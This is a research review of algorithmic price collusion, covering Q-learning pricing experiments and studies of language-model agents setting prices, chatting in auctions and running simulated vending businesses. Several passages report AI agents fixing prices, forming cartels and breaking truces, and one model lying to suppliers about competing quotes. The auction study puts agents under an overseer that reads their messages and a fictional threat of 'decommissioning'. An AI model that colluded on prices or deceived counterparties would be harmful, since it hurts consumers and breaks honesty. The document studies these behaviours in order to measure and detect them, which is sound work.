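### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues ran the two-firm logit market with 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and 1,000 sessions of each. A session ended when neither program's estimate of the best price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range values of both settings, this took 850,000 periods on average, or about 24 years if firms change prices every 15 minutes.

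The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the combinations, and 0.85 in the main experiment. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. The programs earned much less when collusion could not work. Without memory of past prices, they earned little more than they would have anyway because the price list was coarse. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the two-firm threshold of 0.39, the index was 0.16.

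To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the forced cut was small, both programs set even lower prices before recovering. Calvano and colleagues regard this further drop as evidence of punishment, because there is no obvious reason for prices to fall further if they are merely settling back to their old level.

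### High prices without threats

Programs can also reach high prices by mistake. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated firms that operate batteries in an electricity market and concluded that apparent collusion could come from too little exploration. A program that stops experimenting too soon may never discover that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes the same failure in a theoretical model, where Q-learning firms lock in a high price.

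Asker, Fershtman and Pakes attributed high prices to programs learning only from the prices they charged. Their programs either had no memory or gave no weight to future profit, so collusion could not be an equilibrium, but prices still settled far above cost. A program's estimate of the profit from a low price may date from a time when the rival's price was low too. If the program never tries that price again, it never learns how much it would now gain by undercutting. When the programs also calculated what every other price would have earned and updated all their estimates at once, prices fell to the competitive level.

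Firms that use simpler pricing rules can make a related mistake. Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Misspecified Explore-then-Exploit Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied firms that test some prices, fit a flawed model of demand and then charge what the model recommends. Prices can reach the monopoly level if the firms explore symmetrically. The logit market shows how this could happen when each firm's model leaves out its rival. If one firm raises its price by 0.10 from the Nash level, its share of customers falls from 47 to 37 per cent. If both firms raise their prices by that amount together, each keeps 46 per cent. A firm that ignores its rival would conclude from the second case that customers hardly care about price.

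Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel question whether a firm would want to use Q-learning. Their 2022 working paper, *Artificial Collusion*, shows that non-collusive strategies can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced cut, and that Q-learning can lose to a simple alternative. They argue that researchers should judge a program by the firm's actual objective, which includes profits during learning. This is a serious problem for the standard test because, at a discount factor of 0.95, the first 100 periods carry more than 99 per cent of the weight in discounted profits, when the program sets nearly all its prices at random. A real firm that changed prices every 15 minutes would discount each period far less, but it would still not wait decades for its software to learn.

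Firms could instead train their programs in a simulator before using them. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing programs that had trained with different partners. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The programs had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular partner.

### The reply and the state of the dispute in 2026

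Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that some high prices are mistakes. They call collusion genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains it, and spurious if the programs are merely missing a chance to earn more. They attribute the results of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes to the starting values in the table.

Those programs began with estimates of what each price would earn that were all far too high. Each price a program tried earned less than estimated, so the program moved on to another, and this replaced random exploration. Calvano and colleagues compared the two methods in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Programs with no memory settled on prices well above cost if they started with high estimates. If they explored at random, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost.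 Programs with memory and random exploration also priced competitively when they put little weight on future profits, but earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit when they put enough weight on them.

This is a good answer to the claim that Q-learning always produces high prices by mistake. It also explains why the original study passed its placebo conditions. But it doesn't show that the punishments are strong enough to deter every profitable price cut.

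Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested that on 1,024 trained pairs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They switched off learning, repeated the forced price cut, and ran several other tests.

| Result | Pairs, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Rival lowers its price after a forced cut | 1,013 |
| Prices return to their earlier path after a forced cut | 1,006 |
| The one-period forced cut loses money | 946 |
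| Rival lowers its price after a forced *increase* | 960 |
| Neither program could earn more by changing its strategy | 1 |

The first three rows confirm the 2020 findings. The price index was 0.67, which corresponds to a profit index of about 0.86 if both firms charge the same price. The fourth row confirms an earlier finding by Epivent and Lambin, which Calvano and colleagues had called puzzling in their reply. The finding is weak evidence against punishment, since a grim trigger also reacts to any departure from the agreed price.

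The last row is much more damaging. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable strategy against each trained program, taking its reactions into account, and found that switching to it would raise discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The programs deter a single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy, but not a better-planned deviation. They also found that in 914 pairs the learned strategies lead back to the same prices from all 225 situations, so prices in those pairs must recover after a forced cut or any other disturbance. Even pairs of random tables returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, though much more slowly. The overshooting in the 2020 study is therefore weaker evidence than it looked, because a path through such a table need not be smooth.

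The two studies still conflict. Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that in about half of their sessions each program was playing a best response to the other, at least in the situations that arose in normal play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier calculation considered only one price change at a time, and so missed plans that involve several. Their own programs also trained under a somewhat different procedure. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best strategy shrank to 10.4 per cent, though five pairs is a very small sample. Both groups have published their code, so someone could settle the matter by running the newer calculation on a large set of the original sessions.

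Everyone in this dispute agrees that these programs reach high prices in the standard market, but they disagree about why, and about whether it would happen outside a simulator. The June 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that competition agencies have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms in general. It points out that the competitors must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which suggests an explicit agreement. Current evidence suggests that Q-learning programs learn to punish simple price cuts, but that their high prices also depend on neither program finding a better strategy.

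### Letting firms choose their programs

A firm may not keep a program that colludes if a more profitable one is available. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit those that appear to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked which programs firms would choose if each took the other's choice into account.

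One study trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs and sorted them by how well they colluded with their training partners and how well they held up against a rival designed to beat them. Firms could choose from three of these groups, each with three learning rates, or use an untrained program. The study then had programs that had not trained together compete for 10,000 periods, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. It looked for equilibria, in which neither firm would gain by switching to another option.

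When both firms had a unit cost of 1, collusion persisted. In one equilibrium, both firms chose a fast-learning program that had colluded in training but was easy to exploit, and the profit index was about 0.70. In another, both chose at random among three options, and the index was about 0.50. When one firm's unit cost fell to 0.8, that firm did best with a program that had colluded little in training, and collusion disappeared. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.76 even when one firm's cost was twice the other's, but their programs had trained together with identical settings.

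Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*. When designers chose the settings of their learning algorithms competitively, prices ended up nearly competitive. The difference may be partly due to the options available to firms. In the study by Luo and colleagues, firms chose among programs that had each been trained alongside a partner with the same settings.

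Luo and colleagues also tested language models, with prompts similar to those of Fish and colleagues. The options differed in the advice in the prompt and in the history of earlier play that the model saw. Among six options for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, two survived as equilibrium choices, and both led to nearly full collusion:

- One gave no strategic advice but included a history of play against a Q-learning program that colluded and was hard to exploit.
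- The other included a history of play against tit-for-tat, which copies its rival's last move, and advised the model to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it.

With no history and no advice, GPT-5 mini charged the Nash price unless the market started at collusive prices. Past experience therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, and firms that wanted collusion could give the model that experience. But the test was small, with 50 periods and only four possible prices, the highest of which was the monopoly price. GPT-5 nano mostly went straight to the Nash price, although in Lee's four-firm markets, where it could name any price, its prices often drifted far above the monopoly level.

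### Checking the rival, the training and the learning rule

A test should match agents with unfamiliar rivals as well as with training partners or copies of themselves. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched their programs with learning switched off, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Self-play shows what might happen if competitors buy the same software, while play against other models and simple scripted rivals shows whether an agent can collude more widely. Two copies of a language model may coordinate easily just because they reason alike, so a high self-play score doesn't show that the model can collude with different rivals.

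Researchers should also separate training from testing. Turning off learning in a Q-learning program shows what it has already learned, and turning it back on shows how quickly collusion returns and what the firm earns in the meantime. A language model's notes and price history partly serve the same function as a Q-table, so a study should report whether agents start the test with them.

A designer can check whether the learning rule is producing the high prices by running the same learner with no memory or with no weight on future profit. The designer can then vary the starting estimates, the amount of exploration and the number of permitted prices. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiments, raising the number of permitted prices from 15 to 200 cut the price index from 0.64 to 0.23 with the same amount of training. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices,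 perhaps because their programs trained until their strategies stopped changing.

Designers should also check whether collusion depends on the timing of price changes. Most simulations make both firms change prices at once, but *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulates Q-learning programs that change prices at random moments. Programs with no memory stopped reaching high prices when their updates were mostly independent. Programs that could see the rival's current price colluded whatever the timing, while those that saw only its average price since their own last update colluded only when the firms' updates were mostly simultaneous.

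## Language-model agents that see only prices

Q-learning programs take hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices. Language models can do so within a few hundred, because they learned something in training about how businesses set prices. The prices they set depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the market.

### The GPT-4 experiment and its sequel

Fish and colleagues ran the two-firm logit market 21 times with each of two prompts. The profit prompt warned against undermining profitability, and the undercutting prompt mentioned the extra sales from pricing below a competitor. For each prompt, the researchers multiplied prices and costs by 1 in seven runs, by 3.2 in another seven, and by 10 in the remaining seven.

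In tests with GPT-4, now an older model, the price under the undercutting prompt averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway from the Nash price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.93. Prices were higher under the profit prompt, where some pairs charged more than the monopoly price and total profits were close to the monopoly level.

The paper first appeared in January 2024 and lists no journal. Its title page is dated March 2025, but it includes a rerun from February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The rerun used only the profit prompt, again in 21 sessions. The price averaged 1.79, which gives a price index of 0.70, but the profit index was only 0.43. Two firms both charging 1.79 would have a profit index of 0.89, so in some sessions the prices must have been far apart, or too high or too low to earn much. The median indices were 0.55 for price and 0.60 for profit,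 which suggests that a typical pair did moderately well and a few did badly.

GPT-4 pairs also stayed above the Nash price when one firm had a better product and when demand varied at random. The random demand was a mild test, because each firm could still see its rival's past prices in the history table and so never faced the false alarms in Green and Porter's model.

### How agents react to each other's prices

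To see whether the GPT-4 agents were responding to each other, Fish and colleagues fitted this equation to periods 101 to 300:

$$p_{i,t} = k_i + \gamma\,p_{i,t-1} + \lambda\,p_{j,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

Here $k_i$ is a constant for each firm in each session, $\gamma$ measures how closely a firm sticks to its own last price, and $\lambda$ measures how closely it follows its rival's last price. Under the profit prompt, $\gamma$ was 0.48 and $\lambda$ was 0.10. Under the undercutting prompt, $\gamma$ was 0.28 and $\lambda$ was 0.02, barely distinguishable from zero. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with rewards and punishments that were stronger under the profit prompt, which also produced higher prices.

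The reactions are too small to show much punishment. If a rival lowers its price by 0.10 and keeps it there, the agent would eventually lower its own by 0.10 × 0.103/(1 − 0.484), or about 0.02, according to the profit-prompt estimates. A short-sighted firm that never punishes would lower its price by about 0.04, because its most profitable price falls when its rival's does. Two prices that drift in the same direction would also produce a positive $\lambda$.

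The agents' notes give some further evidence. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mention a price war, but 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Planting such a sentence in an agent's notes raised its next price slightly.

### Telling agents how much the future matters

In theory, impatient firms collude less. Fish and colleagues tested this in spring 2025 by adding an instruction to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The price averaged 1.685 in 12 sessions, compared with 1.689 without the instruction. The agents' plans mentioned price wars more often with the instruction than without it, perhaps because it drew attention to the future.

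This is weak evidence against the theory, because the new sentence gave the agents no reason to stop colluding. A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers its profit sooner, and a discount factor of only 0.39 is enough to sustain the monopoly price in the two-firm market.

Keppo and colleagues gave their DeepSeek agents the discount factor as a number, and the agents responded strongly to it. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, in five sessions per condition. The table shows the average price in each condition and the profit index two firms would have if both charged it. "Patient" means a discount factor of 0.95, and "impatient" means 0.

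| Pair | DeepSeek: price | DeepSeek: profit index | GPT-5 mini: price | GPT-5 mini: profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 0.83 |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0.00 | 1.05 | −1.75 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between the two agents weaken collusion in both models. Prices do fall in both, but by the profit index, the differences made collusion between GPT-5 mini agents more successful. The patient GPT-5 mini pairs charged so much that they earned little more than the Nash profit, while the mixed pairs came much closer to the monopoly profit.

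The last row is also odd, because a firm that cares only about today's profit should charge 1.47, as the DeepSeek agents did, but GPT-5 mini charged little more than cost. For that model, a discount factor of zero seems to work as a cue to cut prices rather than as a weight in a calculation. An explicit instruction to avoid tacit collusion had the same effect, lowering the price of patient pairs from 2.31 to 1.04. This doesn't show that the agents understood what competitive pricing is, though a regulator might still welcome the result.

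Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people respond much more strongly to the expected length of a game after they have played several. But the DeepSeek agents responded to their discount factor in the only game they played.

### From two agents to five

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents, ten sessions of each. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level, which they set at the two-firm Nash price of 1.47 in every case. The Nash price falls as firms enter, so their figures understate the markup in these larger markets. The table shows the markup recalculated for each number of firms, along with Horstmann's averages for people who set prices.

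| Sellers | Agents' price | Rise over 1.47 | Rise over the market's own Nash price | Agents' price index | Human price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 | |

Groups of two and four agents scored about the same as people, although the human markets had a different demand function and ran for only 60 periods. Groups of five still set prices a quarter of the way to the monopoly price. Their true average was probably higher, because the five-agent sessions never met the criterion for stable prices, and in such cases Keppo and colleagues recorded the lowest price in the final period.

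Groups of three agents charged 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three firms but also a round number. One agent explained that 2.00 matched its competitors' prices, and it gave no profit calculation. Hanaki and Masiliūnas's participants were similarly drawn to the number 10. Repeating the three-agent sessions with all prices and costs multiplied by 3.2 would show whether the agents had found the monopoly price or just a convenient number.

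The time to reach a stable price also rose with the number of agents, from 195 periods with two to 542 with four. Part of this increase may come from the criterion for stability, which requires every pair of sellers to stay within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods in a row. Two sellers form one pair and five form ten, so a larger market can fail the criterion even if each agent behaves as steadily as before.

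### Four models in one market

Lee held the number of firms at four and varied which models ran them, using the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. In four of the 11 markets, one model ran all four firms; in six, two models ran two firms each; and in the last, each model ran one firm. Lee ran 20 sessions of each market. When one model ran all four firms, the average profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was low because its firms set prices far above the monopoly level, not because they competed.

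| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of the same models' own markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Pairs that included Gemini scored higher than the average of the two models' single-model markets, and the other mixtures scored lower. None of the seven differences is statistically significant on Lee's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the direction of the overall pattern is more believable than any single difference.

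Lee attributes the pattern to each model's opening price and when it stops changing its price. Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models nearly stopped changing them. A market with Gemini in it starts at a higher price, so its price tends to stop falling at a higher level.

The opening prices may come from the prompt, which gives a unit cost of 1.00 and allows prices from 0 to 5. Claude's 2.50 is the middle of that range, and Gemini's 3.00 is midway between the cost and the ceiling. If the models choose their opening prices this way, a higher ceiling would raise their scores even if customers and costs stayed the same. Lee used only one ceiling, so repeating the experiment with a ceiling of 4 or 8 would be an easy way to test this.

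Because the agents freeze early, the length of the market also matters less for them than for people. In Lee's 300-period pilot with single-model markets, scores for periods 151 to 200 were almost identical to those for periods 251 to 300, whereas the human duopolies in Heidelberg changed considerably after their first 400 periods.

GPT kept changing its prices. Markets without GPT settled in 102 of 120 sessions, and markets that included it settled in 11 of 100.

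### The price leader's share

In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to keep prices high but earned less than the models that followed it. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. With prices six cents lower, each DeepSeek firm earned more than each Gemini firm, by 28 per cent of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit. Gemini also earned slightly less than Claude when the two shared a market. It earned more than GPT, the only one of the four models that did not settle on stable prices.

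Claude came first in the markets with all four models, with a profit index of 0.16 to DeepSeek's 0.12, although Lee reports the same ranking of DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT for these markets.

Fish and colleagues had seen something similar with GPT-4. When one firm used the profit prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt, the firm with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. Much of this follows from how demand works in the logit market, where a firm that prices slightly below its rival wins many more customers and gives up little on each sale. It is still unclear why the higher-priced firm tolerates being undercut. Lee's Gemini agents rarely responded to a late undercut, so their partners kept the advantage for the rest of the session.

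### Other kinds of rival

Differences between models do not always reduce collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired their 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek agent with a 14-billion-parameter version, the price barely changed, from 1.80 to 1.78. The pair took 458 periods to settle, more than twice as long as two copies of the larger model. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. The agents in that experiment competed by choosing quantities, and they ran on three small models from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

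Pairing the DeepSeek agent with a trained Q-learning program brought the price close to the Nash equilibrium price. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 when the program had stopped learning and 1.58 when it continued. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to the two algorithms' inability to interpret each other's signals. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learning programs also stopped colluding for the most part when they were paired with copies they had not trained against. A control group of re-matched Q-learning pairs would show whether the language model contributed to the lower price.

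### Changing what the agents see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) started from a close copy of the Fish design and changed one part at a time. Its agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the two-firm logit market, with five sessions of each version. The unchanged copy produced prices near the monopoly level.

Changing the form of the agents' answers had almost no effect on prices, which stayed near the monopoly level whether agents chose from 21 listed prices or gave a probability for each price and had one drawn at random. Changing the information agents received had a much larger effect. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price index, as did replacing the period-by-period history with a summary of average sales and profit at each price. Doing both lowered the index further, and it fell to 0.13 when agents also answered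 with probabilities and made a new decision only every 50 periods. Showing fewer past periods without summarising them did not lower prices. Individual sessions varied widely, so these figures are rough.

Bichler and colleagues found an equally sharp contrast in a market with identical products, where the cheapest firm gets every customer. Agents in the original format kept prices high enough that customers received only 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. Agents using the same model left customers with 95 per cent when they saw summaries, did not see rivals' prices and answered with probabilities. A developer who replaces the full history with a summary to save money could therefore change how competitive a market is without changing the model.

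Keppo and colleagues' version of the information test hid the rival's prices from only one agent, and the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. In one session they describe, the agent without the data stayed at 1.60 and did not follow its rival's attempts to go higher, so the rival settled at 1.55 and took the larger share of the customers.

Hiding a rival's prices from an agent does not guarantee competition. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent in the original format with one that saw summaries and answered with probabilities. The two sold identical products with a unit cost of 0.10 and a price ceiling of 0.36. The market price settled at about 0.36 when the second agent could see its rival's prices. When those prices were hidden, the second agent learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices, and the market price cycled around 0.26. Both prices were well above cost,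 but each result comes from a single session.

These results fit Stigler's argument about secret price cuts. The human evidence on seeing rivals' choices also supports it, but only weakly. The strongest human result about information is that people compete harder when they see what their rivals earn. The agents in these experiments never saw their rivals' profits, so this result remains untested for them.

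### Agents that choose quantities

Experiments with quantity competition have mostly used older models. Lee summarises one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o ran two firms that each sold two goods, and each firm had lower costs than its rival for one of them. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the good that its rival could make more cheaply. A firm with higher costs would produce less of a good even under competition, so specialisation alone does not show an agreement to divide the market. The evidence of collusion is how far each firm's output falls below its own Nash quantity.

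*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) also used models from the GPT-4 period, but its design is worth reusing. Each firm chose its output and an investment that reduced its costs. The first experiments matched a language model against two simple kinds of rival, with three sessions per model against each. One rival always produced the Nash quantity, and the other chose the most profitable response to the previous period's output. GPT-4 reached the Nash outcome in every session against both rivals, taking 30 periods on average against the first. GPT-4o reached it in two of its three sessions against each rival.

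They then matched GPT-4 with itself in nine sessions of 300 periods. Output fell as low as half the Nash level, and average prices late in the sessions ranged from about 1.1 to more than 1.8 times the Nash price. The highest prices were about twice the Nash price, although the abstract describes them as "200% above" it, which would be three times the Nash price.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents restricted output deliberately, because they invested close to the most profitable amount throughout. But that amount was the maximum the rules allowed, which is much easier to find than the best output against a rival that keeps changing. The sessions against simple rivals are better evidence that GPT-4 could optimise, but another learning agent is harder to respond to than a fixed rule. Waltman and Kaymak's Q-learning programs also show that restricted output can be a mistake.

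With five firms of unequal size, prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash price in three sessions. The four largest firms held back output, while the smallest, with 5 per cent of the market, expanded its output and earned more than twice its Nash profit. The price leader's problem in Lee's markets therefore also appears in a quantity market. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest firms with programs that always chose the most profitable short-run response, the price fell almost to the Nash level.

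People show less restraint than GPT-4 did in quantity-setting markets with many firms. Huck and colleagues' groups of five produced 7 per cent more than the Nash quantity. GPT-4's restraint may reflect the model, the unequal firms or the much longer sessions, and three sessions are too few to separate these explanations.

### Prompt, model or format

Changing either the prompt or the model can move a score across most of the scale. Given the same prompt, Lee's four models had profit indices from −0.15 to 0.79. An instruction to avoid tacit collusion lowered GPT-5 mini's prices from well above the monopoly level to just above cost. In 2024, Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid against each other in auctions. Bidders kept 11.5 per cent of the item's value as profit when the prompt pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits, but 0.6 per cent when it pointed out that higher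 bids win more often.

Nobody can yet say which matters more in general, because the effect of an instruction depends on the model. Changing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0 lowered the DeepSeek price by 0.33 and the GPT-5 mini price by 1.27. In Lee's account of the Bracale Syrnikov experiment, forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but external enforcement did.

The format of the test also matters. GPT-5 mini charged 2.31 when it could name any price, but it often charged the Nash price in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where it had only four prices to choose from. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but neither result alone would justify calling the model collusive or competitive.

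A study comparing models should run each one with several prompts, including at least one that mentions undercutting and one that does not. It should also vary the price ceiling and the layout of the history. If the models' ranking stays the same, it probably reflects a difference in their propensity to collude. If the ranking changes, the study should report a separate score for each combination of prompt, ceiling and layout, because an average across prompts would depend mostly on which prompts the researchers wrote.

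## Language-model agents that can talk to each other

People collude far more successfully when they can talk, and language-model agents that can message each other also propose price fixing, often within a few rounds. It is harder to tell whether the messages raise prices, and whether the agents would have tried to collude without a private channel to their competitors.

### A metals auction with seller chat

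*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where buyers and sellers both post prices. Language models played five sellers, whose cost was $80 per lot of metal, and five buyers, who valued each lot at $100. In each of 30 rounds, a program paired the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Each agent could trade one lot per round. In the chat condition, each seller could also send the other sellers one message per round, which they read in the next round.

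The main sessions, ten with chat and ten without, used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Agrawal and colleagues took $90, halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value, as the competitive price. Average asks stayed above $90 and moved closer together over time in the sessions with chat, but were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds in those without.

Two further conditions put outside pressure on the sellers. In one, a message from a fictional CEO told sellers that management was scoring the average price of their trades, and that they would be "decommissioned" if they didn't keep healthy margins. In the other, sellers learned that an overseer was reading their messages and that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. If the overseer, another language model, gave the messages its top score for collusion, the program limited all later messages to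 five characters.

The last column of the table is a rough estimate, found by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average margin.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots traded, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| Chat | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
| Chat and overseer | 86.24 | 365 | 58 |
| Chat and CEO message | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |
| Chat, overseer and CEO message | 96.16 | 450 | 28 |

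Chat clearly changed sellers' asking prices, but its effect on trade prices is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the trade price runs from 88.1 to 92.9 with chat and from 86.2 to 89.7 without. Sellers also seem to have earned less when they could talk, though that difference is uncertain too. They held out for high prices, buyers refused to pay them, and many lots went unsold. Sellers would have earned 1,500 in total if every lot had traded at 90. On a profit index where that outcome scores 0 and selling every lot at 100 scores 1, every condition in the table scores below −0.5.

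The benchmark is also doubtful. With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, everyone is willing to trade at any price between 80 and 100, so every price in that range is a competitive equilibrium. A trade at 96 may just mean that the sellers bargained harder than the buyers. Adding a sixth seller would fix this, because six sellers competing for five buyers should drive the price down to 80. A price that stayed well above 80 would then be a sign that sellers were holding back.

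The CEO message had the largest effect on prices, but that effect is weak evidence of collusion. The message rewards a high average price per trade rather than a high total profit, so a seller acting alone would have reason to wait for an expensive sale. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers may have become more reluctant to cut prices even if they weren't colluding. Running the CEO message with chat turned off would help separate the two explanations.

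The choice of model mattered less. Sellers using GPT-4.1 traded at an average price of 91.44 and sellers using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 88.63, with overlapping confidence intervals. A mixed group of three GPT sellers and two Claude sellers averaged 89.37 and had the highest average profit of the three groups.

### Scoring coordination with a model judge

Agrawal and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, rate each seller's coordination in every round from 1 (little or none) to 4 (a great deal), because prices alone could not show what the sellers intended. The model read each seller's reflections, plans and notes but not its messages. Ratings were significantly higher when the sellers could chat and higher still with the CEO message.

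To check the judge, they had it rate 500 rounds ten times each, with no human raters for comparison. The ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that the judge is consistent but not that it is right, because a model that misreads a certain phrase will probably misread it the same way each time.

Leaving out the messages doesn't hide the condition from the judge either, because a seller's notes can reveal it. In one published example, the notes refer to "coalition discipline" and to messages among sellers. The judge would give such a round a high score whether or not the coalition affected any price. Some behaviour is also ambiguous. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a seller who lowers its ask by one cent during a lull may be signalling a wish to cooperate, but that is also the cheapest way to undercut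 a rival.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes a second auction experiment, which relies even more heavily on a model judge. Each game had three buyers and three sellers and lasted eight rounds. The prompt told each agent to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session" and did not mention coordination. It also described the agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and put risk checks outside its mandate. Agents could send messages through a channel that the prompt compared to WhatsApp, or leave the message empty to stay silent.

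OpenAI's o3 then read the game logs and gave each agent an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4, with 11 other models from 2025 in between. Many of the quoted messages are unmistakably collusive. One seller asks the others to "set all asks at 63 next cycle", and others draw up rotas for who will win each round.

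The percentages deserve less trust than the quotations. The post doesn't report how many games each model played or compare prices with and without the channel, and the judge was one of the models under test. The judge's errors are easiest to see in the games where sellers could still message buyers but no longer each other. DeepSeek R1 told a buyer to bid 50 against its own ask of 14, so that they would trade at 32 and "undercut others". The judge scored this 10 out of 10 and called it textbook collusion. Such a private deal might break the rules of a sealed-bid auction, but undercutting rivals to win a customer is the opposite of fixing prices with them.

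Researchers can check the judge's accuracy by testing it on conversations whose correct label they already know, including hard bargaining, small talk and refusals as well as real price fixing. People who don't know which condition a transcript came from should also label a sample. It also helps to replace a single score with specific questions, such as whether anyone proposed a price or a division of customers, whether a competitor accepted, and whether the agreed price appeared in the next round.

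### Price fixing as one task among many

In an auction, sellers have little to talk about except prices. In a simulated business, agents have many other things to do, so a proposal to fix prices is less obviously prompted by the set-up. The best-known example is Vending-Bench Arena, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real and simulated businesses.

The Arena builds on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a single-player test in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers by web search, orders by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. According to the prompt, it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may collaborate and trade with one another, but each gets its own score.

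Price cartels formed in several rounds of Arena tests in 2026. In July the contestants were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 noted that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

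Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in four Arena games in September. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. The two models faced different rivals, and four games is a small sample, but the refusals show that the absence of collusion wasn't due to a lack of opportunity. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers about competing quotes, so its restraint about cartels did not extend to honesty in general.

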